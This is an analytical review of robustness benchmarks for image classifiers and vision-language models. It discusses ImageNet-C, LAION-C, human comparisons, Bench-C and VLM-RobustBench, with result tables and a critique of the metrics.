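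The wider Instagram networks trained on the same images as the narrowest, so they had the same exposure to damaged images. From the narrowest to the widest, error on corrupted images fell by about 5 points, less than the roughly 8 points the line predicts. These estimates are rough because the line averages over a different set of corruptions, but they give no sign that corruption error reflected progress among these four networks that clean error did not.

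### Current scores

Scores have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* reports an mCE of 19.6 for its own model, the lowest of the nine large models it compares and among the lowest published. This corresponds to an error of roughly 15% on corrupted images, about four points above the model's clean error, compared with a gap of 37 points for ResNet-50.

| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
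| DINOv3 | 11.6 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| Web-DINO | 14.1 | 31.2 |
| Franca | 15.2 | 40.0 |

ImageNet-C still distinguishes between large models. Across all nine models, mCE ranges from 19.6 to 40.0, and clean error accounts for only about half of the variation. But the best model has little room to improve, because wrong labels keep both clean and corruption error above zero.

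Other results for web-trained models are much worse. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from a CLIP model that classifies only 25.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Its accuracy is 55.0% on brightness and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. These figures are so low that they are probably for severity 5, the highest level, and one of the smaller CLIP models. Few people post photographs that noisy, so a web collection may contain many images with mild noise and almost none with severe noise.

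In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They measured how much each edit changes a model's embedding, the list of numbers that represents an image, and found that the models were generally not robust. JPEG files are common on the web, so seeing them in training doesn't seem to be enough to make embeddings stable. A changed embedding doesn't always change the predicted class, but they also found that the edits lowered accuracy on tasks that use the embeddings.

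### Is exposure the explanation?

If exposure explained the low corruption errors, training on more web images should bring large gains on ImageNet-C. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an alteration, and averaged it over six kinds of alteration, one of which was ImageNet-C. Their fit, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale, was

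$$\text{ASR}=-0.46\log_{10}(x_{\text{data}})-12.53\log_{10}(x_{\text{model}})+137.67$$

Here $x_{\text{data}}$ is the number of training images and $x_{\text{model}}$ is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the failure rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in images lowers it by only half a point. Large models are usually trained on large datasets, so the fit can't cleanly separate the two effects, but it gives little support to the idea that the amount of data is what matters.

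Zimmerli and colleagues looked at each alteration separately and found that more data helped much less on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions. They suggest that large collections contain artwork but typically lack noise, blur and weather effects. But in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

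Zimmerli and colleagues offered their explanation without searching the training sets, so the direct evidence favours Li and colleagues. The small benefit of extra data is also consistent with exposure to corrupted images during training. Mintun and colleagues showed that a network can learn a corruption from very few relevant examples, so a set of 14 million images may already contain enough, in which case billions more would add little.

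Four CLIP-type models of the same nominal size, ViT-L/14, give a closer comparison. For each model, the table shows the share of correctly classified clean images that it gets wrong in their ImageNet-C versions.

| Training set | Images | Severity 1 (%) | Severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 10.4 | 51.6 |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 8.5 | 45.5 |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 6.7 | 41.6 |
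| LAION-2B and COYO-700M (EVA-02) | 2 billion | 5.4 | 29.6 |

Training on six times as many images from the same source lowered the failure rate at severity 5 by 6 points. Training on DFN-2B, which Zimmerli and colleagues describe as filtered for quality, gave an even lower rate with fewer images. The filter probably removes damaged pictures, so exposure to such pictures alone can't easily explain that result. The EVA-02 model has the lowest failure rate, but probably differs from the others in more than its data, because EVA models usually go through an extra stage of training on partly hidden images.

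### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues proposed a replacement for ImageNet-C made of distortions that should be rare even on the web. LAION-C has six, each at five levels of intensity:

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts random blocks sideways, displaces the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
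- **Vertical lines** redraws the photograph as short, slightly bent line segments, each in the average colour of its area.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the photograph with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other ImageNet photographs over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** divides the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid and makes alternate cells much lighter or darker.

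The photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. To make the task feasible for people, Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and tool, and removed photographs that could belong to two of them. They kept 273 photographs per class, made 131,040 distorted images from them, and tested 58 models.

Li and colleagues first used their search of LAION-400M as evidence that the old corruptions are more familiar to web-trained models than the new ones. They also compared difficulty. Good models' scores level off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, while their scores on LAION-C are lower and vary more. Li and colleagues reason that if a model solves a test almost perfectly, either the test is familiar or the model can generalise to it, and that a much harder test is probably less familiar.

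However, the difficulty of these corruptions is weak evidence that models are unfamiliar with them. Li and colleagues set the highest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized Transformer could only guess. Geometric shapes cover 62% to 93% of the object, and stickers cover 66% to 92%. Images like these would be hard for any model, whatever its training data.

Their third comparison is more direct. They passed LAION images and test images through a CLIP model and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the two sets of features:

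$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors *μ* are the average features of the two sets, and the matrices Σ describe how the features vary together. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore further from typical web images, at least in the features of one web-trained model. The distance compares whole collections, so it doesn't measure how many LAION images resemble a given distortion, and a few close matches could be enough for a model to learn from.

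### Do the new scores differ from the old ones?

Li and colleagues report that LAION-C separates models better than older test sets do. For nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion web images, they report a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on the other sets. The 27-point figure probably overstates the differences between models. The four models in their detailed results that were pretrained on LAION-2B score 36.4%, 42.3%, 54.8% and 57.3%, a standard deviation of about 10 points. The 27-point figure seems to include differences between intensity levels, which range from easy to impossible by design.

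Even so, a range of 21 points is wide for four models whose clean accuracies differ by only 3.2. The table gives more examples.

| Model | Main pretraining data | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 30 million merged images | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02-L | 38 million merged images | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| ViT-H | LAION-2B | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 47.1 |
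| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 |

The two best models were pretrained on only tens of millions of images, but they were trained to reproduce the features of CLIP-type models, which had trained on about 400 million captioned web images. Their high scores therefore depend indirectly on web-scale training. The ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k beat the one pretrained on LAION-2B by 10.7 points at almost the same clean accuracy, though its smaller image patches may account for part of the difference.

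In pretraining, the EVA models also had to predict the features of hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some models do so well when shapes or stickers cover the object. If so, LAION-C is itself partly familiar to those models.

The rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C largely agree. For 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.66. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the tests agree on about 83% of pairs. This agreement is stronger than one would expect if ImageNet-C scores mostly reflected training on particular corruptions, because LAION-C uses very different distortions. Li and colleagues, however, stress the disagreements.

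Clean accuracy also closely predicts LAION-C scores. The correlation between the two is 0.95 across the 16 image classifiers in the detailed results, and 0.90 among the ten with clean accuracy above 85%. This supports the case for clean error more than the case for either corruption test, although 16 models are too few to settle the matter, and several are from the same families.

#### Learning the distortions

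To check that the distorted images still contain enough information to solve the task, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
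| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted images | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Average accuracy on the six distortions rose by 30 points, while accuracy on undistorted images barely changed. Training on a distortion can therefore raise a score greatly without any general improvement, which is the suspicion about ImageNet-C. The gains for shapes and stickers are less certain than the others, because the accuracies that Li and colleagues list for each intensity level don't average to the figures above.

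Like its predecessor, LAION-C is public, so a future web collection could include its images, even though Li and colleagues ask others not to train on them except for analysis.

### Comparison with people

In 2018, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues found that people recognized distorted images far better than networks did, so a network with a lower corruption error was also closer to human performance. Li and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with LAION-C.

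Nineteen students each judged 600 images in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Participants earned a bonus for each block of images on which they passed a set accuracy. The table compares their accuracy with that of the two EVA models, in percent.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA-02-L |
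|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| **Average** | **47.0** | **55.2** | **67.5** | **66.8** |

The best models are about level with the best people on the three distortions that break up the whole image, and well ahead on the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. The 55.2% for the best person averages the top human score on each distortion. No individual achieved it, since each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the models' lead over any real person is larger.

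The conditions favoured the models in some ways. The models had trained on ImageNet, the source of the photographs, while the participants had a short warm-up and a few seconds per image. Li and colleagues also think that models use the bits of background visible between the stickers. This is a legitimate way to guess that an image shows a boat, but it has little to do with recognising the boat itself.

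Accuracy doesn't reveal whether two observers fail on the same images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. If two observers are each right 60% of the time, they would agree on 52% of images by chance. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.375. A κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance.

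κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.45. Li and colleagues note that *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and others, 2021) reported similar values for older models. The newer models are much more accurate but still don't fail on the same images as people. Li and colleagues conclude that a better score on such tests now indicates superhuman vision and, in that sense, less human-like vision.

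Orhan's earlier results supported the same conclusion. The widest Instagram network had an mCE 21 points lower than the ImageNet-trained one, but its shape bias rose only from 25.9% to 42.8%, compared with 95.9% for people. It also remained vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which adjust an image in small steps to cause an error. It classified 29.7% of images correctly under a 10-step attack and 0.0% under a 50-step attack.

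People still outperform models in some comparisons. Zimmerli and colleagues laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs from ten easy classes and tested six people without a time limit. The people were more than 93% accurate at every pattern strength. At the highest strength, a mid-sized DINOv2 scored 86.5%, a CLIP model 69.1% and a plain ResNet-50 26.2%. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that "humans are more robust than models", but they tested only five models, none as large as the EVA models that did best on LAION-C, and each person judged only 25 images at each strength.

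### Models that take images and text

Many people now use image recognition through chatbots that answer questions about pictures. Li and colleagues tested two such models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on LAION-C. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person but below the best image classifiers. Most other corruption tests of such models use multiple-choice questions, and their results conflict on whether accuracy on clean images predicts robustness.

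Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called Bench-C. They selected its 849 questions from 4,000 in six existing benchmarks, keeping mainly those on which corruption made three small models change their answers. They then applied 19 corruptions at five severities and tested 13 larger models. The table shows five of the larger models, with accuracy under corruption calculated from the other two columns.

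| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss under corruption (points) | Accuracy under corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 11.5 | 55.2 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0 | 9.6 | 53.4 |
| SAIL-VL | 58.0 | 6.3 | 51.7 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | 4.0 | 40.1 |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2 | 4.1 | 31.1 |

The most accurate model on clean images lost the most accuracy under corruption, and across all 13 models the correlation between clean accuracy and the size of the drop is 0.88. Sui and colleagues take this as a sign that capability and robustness differ. But corruption reverses the order of only three of the 78 possible pairs of models, so someone choosing a model for damaged images could safely choose by clean accuracy.

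The raw loss is also biased against good models, as relative mCE is. If each question had four options, random guessing would score 25%. Emu3 scores only about 10 points above that and loses 4 of them, or 40%. Qwen2.5-VL scores about 42 points above it and loses 11.5, or 28%.

Sui and colleagues found that corruption turned 12.0% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. The average fall in accuracy, 7.2 points, therefore understates how many answers changed. They suggest that most of the corrections reflect unstable answers rather than better recognition, because severe corruption produced more corrections but also turned more right answers wrong. Accuracy on ImageNet-C also offsets losses with gains in this way.

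A second test, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), covers 49 types of alteration in 133 settings, including some that ImageNet-C lacks, such as rotation, enlargement, watermarks and turning the picture upside down. The main comparison covers nine models from four open families, tested on two sets of questions. MMBench depends mostly on what is in the picture, and MMMU-Pro on expert knowledge and reasoning.

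Saxena and colleagues found that how bad an image looks to a person poorly predicts how much it lowers a model's accuracy. On MMBench, strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Enlargement and elastic distortion lowered it most, by up to 34 points. Turning the image upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of the 42 alterations with severity levels did, even at their highest severity. Corruption error is based on the assumption that higher severity means a harder image, and it gives most of the weight to blur, noise and compression. A model could therefore do well on ImageNet-C and still fail when software resizes a picture.

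To allow for questions that a model can answer from the text alone, Saxena and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy by what they call visual gain:

$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy under the alteration}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy without the image}}\times100$$

A score of 100 means that the altered image is no more useful than no image. Unlike the relative mCE of Hendrycks and Dietterich, the measure does not need AlexNet as a baseline, and it removes the advantage of models that make little use of the image. But it is unreliable when the image matters little. On MMMU-Pro, the image adds only 7.1 points to the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3-VL, and the model's average relative corruption error is −6.8, which means it did slightly better with altered images than with clean ones.

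Clean accuracy is also related to robustness in opposite directions on the two sets of questions. More accurate models tended to be more robust on MMBench and less robust on MMMU-Pro. The correlation between clean accuracy and average relative corruption error, calculated from the published figures for the nine models, is −0.66 on MMBench and +0.37 on MMMU-Pro. With only nine models, neither correlation is strong evidence, but the pattern on MMBench, where answers depend more on the image, is the same as among image classifiers.

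*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites results from another benchmark, MMRobustBench, that show only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy across 14 corruptions. In Erol's own blur test, a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 500 million both lost 3 points, but the test used only 100 images, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

These tests mostly cover small open models and score each answer separately. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead tested 18 models from the leading companies for consistency. Their 544 questions are easy for people, for example counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the models attempted each question several times.

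The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues counted a family of question variants as solved only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text.

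Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so their results overstate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The results don't involve corrupted images, but the scoring method would suit ImageNet-C, which has 75 versions of every photograph. Two models could both have 15% error on corrupted images, with one failing on all versions of a small share of the photographs, perhaps because their labels are wrong, and the other failing on a few versions of most photographs. mCE gives both models about the same score, although only the second has trouble with corruption.
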